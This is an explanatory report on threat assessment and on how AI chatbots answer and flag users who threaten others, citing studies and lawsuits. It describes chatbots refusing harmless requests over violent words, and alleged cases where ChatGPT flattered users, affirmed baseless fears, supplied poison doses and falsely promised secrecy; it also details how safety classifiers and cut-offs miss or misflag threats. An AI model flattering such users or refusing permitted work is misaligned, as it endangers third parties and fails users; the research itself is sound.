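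In a randomised trial in 40 schools, published in 2012, students who made threats were more likely to receive counselling and less likely to get a long suspension if their school used these guidelines. The trial could not show whether the guidelines prevent serious attacks, which are too rare to measure in 40 schools. Assassins seldom make threats, but Campus Safety's *Threat Assessments* reports that most of the school attackers in Secret Service studies had communicated threats, so staff should not dismiss them.

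### How accurate are the tools?

Clinicians and police also use standard checklists. The HCR-20 covers 20 items about a person's history, present mental state and likely circumstances, and the WAVR-21 is for threats at work. The assessor works through either list and then makes a judgement. Actuarial tools instead add up points to reach a score, and researchers have compared these scores with what people later did.

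A common measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who became violent than to one who did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1. General violence tools tend to have AUCs of around 0.7 in published tests, so they are useful but still make many mistakes.

Warren and colleagues built a model from four facts about the Victorian offenders: mental disorder, substance abuse, age at first conviction and earlier convictions. The model had an AUC of 0.76. It identified 67% of those who were later violent and wrongly flagged 29% of those who were not. The researchers warn that these figures may be too optimistic, because they tested the model on the same people they used to build it.

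Vossekuil and colleagues doubt that general risk factors help much with targeted violence, where a person picks out a victim in advance. Researchers derived most of those factors from studies of offenders and psychiatric patients that measured violence of any kind. A man with none of the usual risk factors may still have bought a gun and followed his manager home, which is a good reason to put the facts of the case first. But while checklists have measured error rates, assessors who start from the facts seldom know how often they are wrong, because when no attack follows, they cannot tell whether they prevented one or whether none was coming.

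### Threats against a current or former partner

A death threat is more informative when it comes from an abusive partner. *Risk Factors for Femicide in Abusive Relationships*, by Campbell, Webster and colleagues, compared 220 women killed by partners or former partners with 343 women who had survived abuse, in 11 American cities. The researchers interviewed the survivors and, for the women who had died, someone who had known the relationship well. Partners had made death threats against 74% of the women who died and 15% of the survivors.

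*Assessing Risk Factors for Intimate Partner Homicide*, by the same researchers, gives an odds ratio of 14.9 for such threats. An odds ratio compares the odds of a factor in two groups, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio for using a weapon on the woman or threatening her with one was 20.2.

These raw figures exaggerate what the threat itself adds, since a man who threatens to kill his partner is also more likely to own a gun and to control her life. After adjusting for other factors, Campbell and colleagues found odds ratios of 2.60 for a threat to kill, 4.08 for a threat with a weapon, 5.44 for access to a gun, and 4.07 for separation from a highly controlling partner after living together. When they also accounted for the worst incident in each relationship, including whether the man had used a gun, the threat with a weapon still made a statistically significant difference,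 but the threat to kill no longer did.

Hindsight may have affected the results, because a friend of a murdered woman has reason to remember every threat. The researchers checked this in a small pilot study of women who had survived attempted murder, and the women's answers agreed well with their friends'. The killings date from 1994 to 2000, but later work supports the main result. *Intimate partner homicide* (Matias, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2020) combined 28 studies and also found threats, particularly with a weapon, among the risk factors.

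Campbell's Danger Assessment turns such factors into 15 questions for the woman to answer. Of the women who died, 83% scored 4 or more, but so did almost 40% of those who survived. Because most abusers never kill, a cut-off of 4 would produce many false alarms. Only a score of 8 or 9 reliably identified women who died, but their average score was just under 8, so a cut-off that high would miss many of them. The questions are still worth asking, since almost half of the murdered women had not recognised how much danger they were in.

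All of the women in the main comparison had already suffered abuse, so these ratios do not apply to an employee who threatens a manager. But if Dana is the user's former girlfriend, they change how an assessor should read his outburst. Suppose he has hit her before, she has just moved out, and he writes, "I'm going to kill her." Even if he mentions no time or weapon, two known risk factors are present, and an assessor should urgently find out whether he can get a gun.

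### Does the strength of the anger matter?

There is little evidence that very strong anger separates people who will kill from those who won't. *Heterosexual Intimate Partner Femicide*, a review of research on men who kill their partners, describes a Spanish study that measured anger and impulsivity in 27 such men and 131 men who had abused their partners without killing them. The only difference it found between the groups was that the killers were older. With just 27 killers, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Because all the men had been violent, it also could not test whether anger affects who becomes violent.

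Hostility was also a poor guide to danger in the Secret Service cases. Attackers chose targets to suit their motives, and one said he would have voted for the man he had tried to kill. Many wanted fame. But Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015* reports that the FBI agent Molly Amman and a colleague studied 56 attacks on public figures from those years and found almost no desire for fame. Motives may change over time, and an assassin's motives are an uncertain guide to a quarrel at work.

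Planned violence can look calm, and that finding does seem to carry over. Vossekuil and colleagues found that ideas of attack had usually developed over weeks, months or years, sometimes while the person appeared normal to everyone else. So a furious paragraph full of capital letters may be less worrying than a calm question about when Dana finishes work. Anger matters more where someone might lash out during an argument. An assessor can probably learn more from a change in a person's usual level of anger than from the level itself.

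### The three messages

An assessor learns nothing from the outburst about the user's means, planning, past violence, losses or restraints. The word "again" suggests a lasting grievance, but most people who dislike their manager have one. In Cornell's terms this is probably a transient threat, which an assessor, like a therapist, could normally resolve with a short conversation.

An assessor would look for facts that connect the story with the user's own life, such as a real manager called Dana. Questions about her address or where to buy a gun nearby would matter much more, because the story does not need true answers to them.

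An assessor can also answer the questions about target and means from the gun message. The user must have watched or remembered Dana's movements. Any colleague might know as much, but a person who is only venting rarely needs to mention it. An assessor would treat the threat as substantive and act quickly to protect Dana. The assessor would still check for past violence, recent losses and restraints, but should not delay protecting Dana to do so.

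Someone who has only the text cannot do that checking. Vossekuil and colleagues insist on confirming facts from several sources, and a chat log has only one, the user. The user may be unusually candid, and months of conversations may show a fixation growing, but the log cannot show whether the user has a record of violence, whether Dana has noticed anyone following her, or whether the user closed the laptop and went to bed. Even the most alarming fact in the gun message depends on the user's word. The brother could confirm in one phone call whether he owns a gun and where it is, but the message doesn't name him.

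## How a chatbot should answer someone who is enraged

When a user mentions a gun, the chatbot can ask where it is while the user is still in the conversation, but a reviewer who reads the message the next morning cannot ask the user anything. The chatbot also replies to every angry user, including the many whose messages no reviewer will see.

The chatbot should try to de-escalate, lowering the user's anger and making violence less likely. It should acknowledge the anger without endorsing the accusation, and ask directly whether the user intends to hurt the person and has the means to do it. It should also slow the exchange down, remind the user of the other person's perspective, and point the user to someone who can help. Throughout, it should refuse anything that would help the user hurt somebody.

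### Does venting help?

Many people think anger subsides once they let it out, an idea known as catharsis. On that view, a chatbot should simply let the user rant about Dana. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies, covering 10,189 participants, to compare activities that calm the body, such as deep breathing, meditation and muscle relaxation, with activities that arouse it, such as running or hitting a punchbag.

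The effects are given as Hedges's *g*, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A negative value means less anger or aggression, and researchers usually call a value around −0.5 moderate. The calming activities had an average effect of −0.63. The arousing ones averaged −0.02, which is almost no effect, although jogging seemed to make people angrier and ball sports seemed to make them calmer.

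Kjærvik and Bushman conclude that their results do not support venting as a way of managing anger. That is a fair conclusion about hitting a punchbag. But the arousing activities they list are all physical, so the results are weak evidence about typing to a chatbot, which could work someone up or calm them down depending on how the chatbot replies.

Even the evidence for calming activities is weaker in the cases most relevant here. When participants had been provoked beforehand, the average effect was only −0.22, and the margin of error just reached zero. The benefit also appeared mainly in participants' own reports (−0.68), while the effect in other people's ratings of them was −0.10, too small to distinguish from none. Dana has more reason to care about how the user behaves than about how calm the user feels. However, calming activities still worked when a digital device delivered them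 (−0.40), and they worked better when they included some rethinking as well as relaxation.

In *AI as your ally* (2025), Hu and colleagues had 150 people vent in two ways, a week apart. According to Singapore Management University, participants recalled a frustrating experience with another person, then either talked to My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, for ten minutes or typed their reflections into a Word document. Talking to the chatbot reduced anger, frustration and fear more than writing did, but it did not significantly change how lonely or how well supported people felt.

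### A trial of calming workplace anger

In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih (2026) ran a larger experiment on a situation much like the user's. They asked 1,208 employed adults in the United States to describe a recent incident at work that had angered them and then discuss it over at least five rounds of messages. The discussion partner was always GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, but about half of the participants believed it was a human expert called Emily Carter.

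In every group, the model used cognitive reappraisal, which means helping someone reinterpret what happened. For example, it might suggest that a rude colleague has troubles of their own. In half of the groups, it also validated the participant's emotion by naming it and treating it as legitimate.

Participants rated their anger from 1 to 7 before and after the conversation, and the average fell from 5.31 to 4.10. The table shows how far it fell in each group.

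| What participants believed | Reappraisal only | Reappraisal with validation |
|---|---|---|
| They were talking to an AI | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| They were talking to a human expert | 1.24 | 1.49 |

Validation therefore seems to help a little, and so does believing that a person is listening. But no group simply waited, so some of the overall drop may have come from writing the story down or from a few minutes passing. Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, validation made only about a quarter of a point of difference.

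A chatbot can treat a user's anger as understandable without claiming to be angry itself. Li and Shih instructed the model to say that it shared the participant's feelings, to match their intensity and to use exclamation marks. That may be harmless with an office grievance, but it would be reckless with someone who has just mentioned a gun.

Neither chatbot experiment measured what participants later did to the person they were angry with. Both started from an incident participants remembered, and neither set out to recruit people who were threatening anyone.

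### The reply, step by step

When a user says that Dana humiliated them at work, the chatbot has heard only the user's side. It can say that being humiliated at work is painful, which is true whatever happened, without agreeing that Dana is a bully. If it begins by questioning the story, the user will probably spend the next several messages trying to prove that Dana deserves the anger.

The chatbot should then ask a plain question, such as "Are you thinking of hurting her?" A user can easily answer a vague one, such as "Are you okay?", without revealing anything. If the user says yes or avoids answering, the chatbot should ask about means and timing, as a therapist would. It should ask one question at a time, because someone who gets four at once can answer only the easiest. It should never promise that the answers will stay private, since company staff may read them and a court can order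 the company to produce them.

Slowing down is harder for a chatbot than for a person because a chatbot answers at once and never gets tired. Li and Shih delayed each reply by 30 to 50 seconds so the model could pass as human, which gave their participants a pause that ordinary users don't get. A chatbot can still keep its replies short, suggest a few slow breaths, and ask the user not to send anything to Dana or go near her tonight. Kjærvik and Bushman suggest even counting to ten might help, because it gives the body time to settle.

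The chatbot should wait until the user is calmer before raising Dana's perspective. In earlier experiments that Li and Shih review, angry people were less likely to take someone else's point of view and more likely to read an ambiguous remark as hostile. Defending Dana in the first reply would probably sound like taking her side. Later, the chatbot could ask what Dana might say about the same meeting, or whether anyone else in the room saw it differently.

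An exception is when the user describes a partner who hits or controls them, because asking them to consider the partner's feelings could do real harm. The chatbot should ask whether the user is safe and help them find support, but it still should not help them take revenge.

The user will also need help that a chatbot cannot give. A union representative or an employment adviser might help with a grievance about a manager, and a friend, a doctor or a crisis line might help with the anger itself. Suggesting a particular person, such as the brother mentioned in the gun message, is usually better than telling the user to "reach out".

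OpenAI trains its models to refuse to give instructions, tactics or planning help that could meaningfully enable violence. After a threat, this can include answers to normally harmless questions, such as when an office car park empties. The chatbot can decline to answer such a question and keep talking about everything else. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a similar approach, called safe completion, in which the model refuses the unsafe part of a request and responds cautiously to the rest where it safely can.

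### Good and bad replies to the outburst and the gun message

A good answer to the outburst could be quite short:

"That sounds humiliating, and it makes sense that you're furious. When you say you're going to kill her, are you thinking about actually hurting her, or is that how angry you are right now?"

Asking whether the user meant the threat takes the words seriously without treating the user as a criminal. Most people will say they didn't mean it, and the conversation can turn to what happened at work. If someone doesn't say that, it is an important sign that the threat may be serious.

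A bad answer would be:

"Dana is clearly a toxic bully who enjoys humiliating you. She'll never change, and you've put up with this for far too long."

This reply presents one side of a story as a fact about Dana's character, adds a motive that the user never mentioned, suggests that patience has run out, and doesn't address the threat. The user might still find it the more comforting of the two replies.

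The gun message needs a firmer reply:

"This is serious, because you have a gun and you know when Dana leaves. Are you planning to go there today? Please move away from the gun, then call your brother and ask him to come and get it. If you think you might go anyway, call emergency services now and tell them you need help to stop yourself hurting someone."

Here the chatbot should mention the gun right away, even if the user is still angry. Putting distance between an angry person and a weapon helps even if the anger lasts. In its reply, the chatbot asks for the brother to come to the user, because the user should not be carrying the gun across town.

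A bad reply to the gun message might look responsible:

"I can't help with violent content. If you are in crisis, please contact a helpline."

Refusing is better than helping with the killing. But if the chatbot only refuses, it doesn't ask about Dana or the gun, and a user who already feels humiliated may take the refusal as one more rejection. For the short story, the chatbot can just help with the scene.

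### How agreement can feed a grievance

Taking the user's side does the most damage when the chatbot does it repeatedly. The user describes a slight, the chatbot agrees that it was deliberate, and the user's next message treats this as settled. The chatbot's next reply then starts from a worse picture of the person the user is angry at. Neither the user nor the chatbot knows that person's side or has any reason to bring it up. Over weeks, an ordinary complaint could grow into the kind of fixation that worries threat assessors.

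*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes a study by Cheng and colleagues of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, in 11 widely used models. The models' responses affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human responses did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating other people. Someone in a quarrel who keeps hearing that they behaved well has little reason to apologise or to ask what the other person meant.

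A friend might push back against an enraged user, but a chatbot that agrees with the user may make the friend's advice seem less necessary. Peart and colleagues describe a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults in which people using a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in November 2026, James Gates of North Carolina alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to poison him (CBS News, *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him*). He claims that she had hundreds of conversations with ChatGPT in the summer and autumn of 2025, and that her frustrations about their marriage turned into detailed planning. He says ChatGPT affirmed baseless fears about him, invented new ones, and supplied doses and ways to hide the poison.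 According to Berg's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* (2026), the alleged delusions were that he was abusive and that he planned to leave her with nothing if they divorced.

No court has tested these claims. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* reports that prosecutors charged the man's wife with attempted murder in October 2025, but the charges were dropped in April 2026 for lack of evidence. OpenAI says it banned her account and gave information to the police.

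If the allegations are true, ChatGPT failed both by supplying doses and by affirming a wife's fear of her husband. It should have refused to give doses, and that failure is relatively easy to recognise. Its response to her fear is much harder to judge, because some wives are right to be afraid, and a chatbot that dismissed their fears would fail people in danger. It could have asked what had happened and suggested a lawyer or a domestic abuse service, which would have been useful whether or not the fear was justified. Gates also alleges that ChatGPT wrongly told his wife that neither OpenAI nor a court could recover her chats. A false promise of secrecy is about the worst answer to give someone who is thinking of hurting another person, because fear of being caught is one of the few things that might stop them.

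Other lawsuits make similar claims about chatbots agreeing with users. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT told him she was spying on him, according to CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role*. The publicly available chats contain no discussion of killing her, so a safeguard that checked only for violent words would have found nothing in them. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* reports a San Francisco woman's allegation that ChatGPT told the ex-boyfriend who was stalking her that she was a manipulator. He had first used it to make sense of their breakup.

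Gates's complaint concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026. Li and Shih used the same model, and their participants came away less angry. The difference may lie in the length of the conversations and in the instructions, since Li and Shih told the model to help people see an event differently. Newer models also seem to flatter less. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, and that two outside groups also found improvements in later models. The outside tests it describes involved delusions and unhealthy dependence, not everyday quarrels in which the user is sane but may be wrong.

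### How well do current models do?

Very little public evidence shows how current models answer someone who wants to hurt another person. In an earlier update, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to de-escalate conversations, focusing on psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. In May 2026 it announced further training that also covered harm to others. In its own tests of long conversations imitating such cases, safe responses improved by 16%. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

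These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If they are relative increases, a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%.

The update includes what OpenAI calls safety summaries, short notes that a model writes about earlier conversations and keeps for a limited time. They could help the chatbot take into account that a user asking about Dana's car today threatened to kill her last week. But the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's tests, so some contain mistakes, and a wrong note about a threat could lead the chatbot to treat someone who was only complaining as a possible danger.

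Peart and colleagues give independent reasons to worry about warning signs that build up slowly. With three mental health support workers, they wrote an everyday conversation in which a user mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In some versions the user mentioned all five in one message, and in others the user spread them through the conversation. The support workers decided in advance what a good response would be.

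GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met that standard in 26–59% of conversations when the signs appeared together, but in only 3–6% when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did better, at 68–97% and 59–87%. The user in these conversations was in distress and threatened nobody, so the percentages do not apply to the gun message. But the same weakness would matter for a grievance, where a user might mention the humiliation on Monday, the brother's gun on Wednesday and the back door on Friday.

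### Ending the conversation automatically

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the conversation shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. The company said the new safeguards would begin to roll out within weeks.

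OpenAI's existing rule on child sexual abuse material gives some idea of how this could feel to the user. When ChatGPT detects a request for such material, it shows a warning and closes the chat, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. Signed-in users can no longer find the chat in their history. OpenAI may also suspend the account, in which case it emails the user an explanation and a link to appeal. OpenAI may handle violence differently.

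Closing the chat has advantages. If safeguards weaken and grievances grow in long conversations, limiting their length removes the setting of the worst alleged failures. A chatbot that has ended the conversation cannot agree with the user or accidentally give them useful information. The interruption might also slow the user down, which is one aim of de-escalation.

But the chatbot may be the only listener the user has. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who believed that a virtual interviewer was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things about themselves than people who thought they were talking to a person. If the chat closes, a user who has told nobody else is left alone, still angry and still with a gun. They may turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, or learn to leave the threats out next time. The company also won't see what the user would have said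 next, which might have shown whether the threat was empty or urgent.

Clinicians tend to move the other way, and see a patient more often as the talk of violence becomes more worrying.

A better design might narrow the conversation instead of ending it. After a serious threat, ChatGPT could refuse to discuss weapons, Dana's movements or who is right in the quarrel, but still talk about calming down, giving up the gun and finding help. OpenAI takes a similar approach with teenagers. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI is restricting what they can learn about weapons from ChatGPT, but that they will still be able to use it to prevent or de-escalate violence.

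Ending the chat makes more sense when the user keeps asking for help with an attack, or when the model has clearly begun to make things worse. Even then, the final message should tell the user whom to call and ask them to move away from any weapon.

### Calming the user instead of reporting them

If a good reply can lower anger, a company might rely on it and never involve the police. The difference in scale gives this idea some support. According to Constantin, OpenAI made just over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and an improvement in how it replies reaches all of them on the day it is released.

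Asking the user a question also does much less harm than reporting them to the police if the chatbot has misread the outburst. Someone who was venting has to give a slightly awkward answer, and no officer comes to the door. The company can act without first deciding who is dangerous, and long before a threat becomes imminent. Users who expect help also have less reason to hide what they are thinking than users who expect to be reported.

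De-escalation probably works best on the people least likely to attack. Someone who is calmly planning a killing has little anger to lower, and can answer a question about intent with "just venting" and carry on. The measured effects are also modest. Li and Shih's participants still rated their anger at about the middle of the scale after talking to GPT-4o. The case for de-escalation is strongest with someone who might lash out within the hour, when a short delay and some distance from a gun could be enough to prevent an attack.

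However well the conversation went, Dana still does not know about the threat. She will leave by the back door at six because she has no reason to change her route or stay at home. Ewing was in the same position when Goldstein found his patient a hospital bed.

De-escalation is therefore enough for the outburst, as long as the user's answer is reassuring. For the gun message, a reviewer should look at it urgently while the chatbot keeps the user talking. The user's answers would help that reviewer, but someone who replies honestly to "Are you planning to go there today?" may think they are only getting support when they are also supplying evidence. A company can defend this when a life may be at stake, provided the chatbot does not lie about who can read the conversation. The company still has to interpret the answers carefully, because an irritated user may sarcastically reply "yes, obviously"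 to the question about hurting Dana.

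## Flagging threats without mistaking jokes, fiction and role-play for them

A reviewer can only judge whether "yes, obviously" was sarcastic if the conversation reaches them. No other user is there to report a threat, so the company relies on software to pick out conversations for staff to read. The same software also processes every joke, song lyric and murder scene that users type.

### From a message to a flag

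The simplest tool is a blocklist, which flags any text containing certain words or phrases. A blocklist containing "kill her" would flag the short story but miss a message saying that Dana won't live to see Friday. A classifier is more flexible: developers train it on texts that people have labelled dangerous or harmless, and it scores how likely each new text is to be dangerous. A reasoning model is slower and costs more to run, but it can work through who is speaking, to whom and why before deciding whether to flag the text.

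The company also has to choose a cut-off, the score at which staff review a conversation. Suppose a system gave the story 4 out of 10, the outburst 6 and the gun message 9. With a cut-off of 5, staff would read both the outburst and the gun message, but with a cut-off of 8 they would read only the gun message, and nobody would check whether the user meant the outburst. With a lower cut-off, staff find more real threats but also have to read more jokes. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model that gives a continuous risk score, so that each service can decide how strict to be.

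Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, used a scoring system like this on the chat logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. A Google model scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched a description, such as a user expressing violent thoughts. The researchers set the cut-off at 7 for most descriptions but at 9 for those about harm, accepting more missed cases in return for fewer wrongly flagged messages.

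A company can also run its tools in sequence. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Sword Health, a digital health company. A small classifier reads every message, and a reasoning model then checks the flagged ones for metaphor, exaggeration and accounts of past events that carry no current risk. The second check can remove wrong flags, but it cannot recover a threat the classifier missed.

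OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* gives no cut-offs or error rates for the company's own tools.

Even with a fixed cut-off, a filter may not always give the same text the same result, so whether anyone reads a borderline message may depend partly on chance. In a study commissioned by a software company, Tuzhykov (2026, *SITO*) ran 2,332 invented cases three times through a commercial filter for harms such as fraud and bullying. The filter gave inconsistent decisions on 3.2% of them.

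### Reading one message, a conversation or several

A system that reads one message at a time cannot take into account that the user mentioned a thriller ten minutes earlier, or that the user has just asked when Dana goes home. Sword Health's classifier reads all the earlier messages, and Areias and colleagues found no sign that it did worse in long conversations than in short ones. Even the psychologists who labelled the test conversations sometimes disagreed about when a conversation became worrying, and when they did, the points they chose were about two turns apart on average.

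More context does not always mean fewer mistakes. The filter that Tuzhykov tested wrongly flagged 3.1% of harmless conversations but only 1.0% of harmless single messages, and it also missed slightly more of the harmful conversations than of the harmful single messages. Some systems add up signs of risk over a conversation, so many mildly worrying messages can together trigger a flag. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tried several such detectors on about 1,000 ordinary chats. The detectors wrongly flagged between 0% and 20% of the chats, depending on the detector and the cut-off. In an earlier sample, one detector flagged all 120 chats because its cut-off was badly chosen. A novelist who spends weeks on a murder plot seems especially likely to set off such a detector.

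Reading several conversations together can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any one of them. Police forces have had the same problem when assessing incidents separately. Peart and colleagues cite a Home Office analysis of British domestic killings in which practitioners in six reviews said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. Some of the police assessments had covered only the latest incident.

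Earlier conversations can clear a user as well as incriminate them. If a user outlines a thriller on Monday and pastes in a message about a gun on Thursday without explanation, Monday's chat contains the evidence that the message is fiction. But using earlier conversations requires the company to keep and search much more of what people have told it.

### Ways to misread a violent sentence

A system may raise a false alarm because it misreads the text, for example by taking a song lyric for a threat. It may also raise one after correctly reading a message as a furious statement about a real manager, because the user would never have hurt her. Better software can reduce misreadings, but it cannot determine from the outburst alone what the user will do.

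Hyperbole is probably the most familiar source of misreadings. Most readers would see at once that the threat in "If Dana books one more eight o'clock meeting, I'll kill her" is out of proportion to the annoyance. An outburst about being humiliated is harder to read because the grievance is more serious.

Jokes often depend on what people know about each other. A user who wants a funny line for Dana's leaving card might type, "Quit on us and we'll hunt you down." The request for a card shows this is a joke, so a system that looked only at the line itself could mistake it for a threat.

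When a user quotes someone, the system has to identify whose words they are. A user might paste in a colleague's email that says, "Tell Dana I'll kill her if she's late again," and ask for help writing a polite reply. The colleague may have made a threat, but the user has not. Song lyrics can be harder to classify. Murder ballads often describe a killing in the first person and name the victim, so a verse pasted without its title can look like a confession.

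A victim may use almost the same words as an attacker. "He says he'll kill me if I leave, and he has a gun" contains a threat, a target and a weapon, but the user is the person in danger. Flagging this message is reasonable if it leads to an offer of help, but suspending her account as though she had made the threat would be a serious mistake.

In Tuzhykov's test, the filter flagged 95% of messages from perpetrators and 90% of victims' accounts of ongoing harm, but only 64% of third-party reports. It correctly left all 126 accounts of past incidents unflagged. None of these cases involved death threats, and Tuzhykov sent the third-party reports without settings that the vendor offers for them. But a similar gap would matter to Dana if a worried colleague asked a chatbot what to do about the user.

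Dialect and translation can make harmless words look violent, or hide a real threat. A British user who says they "could murder a curry" means that they are hungry. Parents in many countries tell their children "I'll kill you" over a broken plate, and a literal translation loses the tone. A classifier may also fail to recognise local slang for a shooting. Tuzhykov's filter wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless texts in Ukrainian and 1.3% of those in English, though the margins of error overlap. It wrongly flagged none of a small sample in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. These results are fairly reassuring about language in general, but the test did not cover violent idioms. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) warns that researchers often overlook models' limited ability to interpret offline context and subtle language about conflict.

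In sample message 2, the story, the user mentions a draft, and the threat is in quotation marks and belongs to a character. A system that considers these clues should not flag the message, but one that scores only the quoted sentence will treat it the same as the outburst. Role-play has fewer such clues. The user and the chatbot both speak in the first person as their characters, and the message that set up the game may be hundreds of turns back. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help their model separate role-play from sincere statements, but it still made mistakes.

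### What tests have measured

There seems to be no published test of how often flagging systems misread threats against other people in ordinary private chats with an AI. The closest evidence comes from Moore and colleagues, whose model marked 133 of 391,562 messages in real chat logs as expressing violent thoughts. Two of the researchers read all 133 and agreed with the model on 82 (62%). They agreed on 69 of the 81 messages marked for suicidal thoughts (85%), so violent thoughts may be harder to recognise than suicidal ones.

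More than a third of the flags for violence were therefore wrong, despite the strict cut-off. The two researchers checked only messages that the model had marked, so they did not measure how many violent thoughts it missed. The users were also far from typical, since all of them had shown signs of delusional thinking.

Areias and colleagues tested Sword Health's system on invented conversations. It caught 92% of those in which someone expressed an intention to harm others, and wrongly put 7% of the rest in that category. However, it flagged about 15% of the conversations that psychologists considered safe, counting flags for self-harm as well as harm to others. The researchers created the violent speakers by rewriting online narratives from the point of view of the person intending harm, so real users may sound different.

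Some of the best published figures come from easier tests. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter from Verily, a health technology company where most of them work, on 1,800 simulated messages. Half described a crisis, such as suicide, abuse or violence towards others, sometimes in slang such as "unalive". The filter missed 9 of these and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 900. But the harmless messages were about matters such as appointments, insurance and diet, so the filter may still struggle with a joke about killing the boss. When the researchers tried it on 794 messages written by people, mostly chosen to test detection of suicide and self-harm, it wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones.

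The same study included a moderation tool that OpenAI offers to developers. It wrongly flagged only one of the 900 harmless messages but missed 523 of the 900 crises, partly because it does not cover all the same kinds of crisis. The comparison also shows that a system can avoid wrong flags by flagging very little.

Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, trained three small open models to pick out 915 threatening texts from harmless ones. When harmless texts outnumbered threats by more than five to one, the best model in each test labelled 95% or 97% of texts correctly. Those scores are less impressive than they sound, because a program that flagged nothing would have scored about 85%. One older method scored almost exactly that while finding hardly any threats.

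A fairer measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of threats found with the share of flags that were correct. The best models scored 84 and 90 out of 100. They are now several generations old, so newer ones may do better. But the threats came from collections of hate speech and threatening writing, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model would judge someone complaining to a chatbot about a manager.

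The labels in such tests are also disputable. *FlexGuard* labels a question about how to cause someone the most physical pain possible as an extreme risk, although a crime writer could ask it. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports the opposite problem. It examined prompts that were labelled harmless but flagged by its model, and judged that a notable portion arguably deserved the flag.

Chatbots make a related mistake when they refuse harmless requests because of violent words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 59% for harmless prompts that sounded alarming and 8% for plain ones. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) traces some refusals in small open models to a single word, and finds that wording also affects how often they refuse harmful requests. A refusal usually leaves a novelist without the scene they asked for, but a flag may lead to a stranger reading their draft.

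A better test would use real conversations and include some that the system had not flagged. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) did this for suicide and self-harm. Clinicians read 600 conversations, randomly sampled from 20,000, without knowing what the software had decided. A chatbot company could do the same for threats, but it would have to let people read private conversations in which nothing had gone wrong.

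### What happened in schools

The best evidence from everyday use comes from American schools, where monitoring software scans what pupils write on school accounts. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press investigation of one such product, Gaggle. In ten months, the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, received more than 1,200 alerts. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. One student said she was flagged for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

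Gaggle says that trained staff check flagged material for mistakes before alerting a school, according to the AI Incident Database. If so, the two-thirds had already passed human screening. A lawsuit by students in Lawrence alleges that Gaggle outsources this work to contractors.

The software also looks for nudity and signs of self-harm, so the figure is not an error rate for threats. Officials may also have dismissed some alerts too quickly. They say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and some parents would accept many mistaken alerts about homework to catch those threats.

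*Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an Associated Press and Seattle Times investigation republished by Value the Markets, also describes a student at an arts school in Vancouver, Washington, who was called to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. In one year, about 10% of the district's students were the subject of an alert, compared with about 25% at her school. Creative work may explain part of the difference, although the students could differ in other ways.

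A mistaken flag can do far more damage if people act on it without asking what the writer meant. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates who had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says that officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

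She ended up there partly because of the software and partly because Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But a vendor that sends alerts to schools should expect some schools to involve the police.

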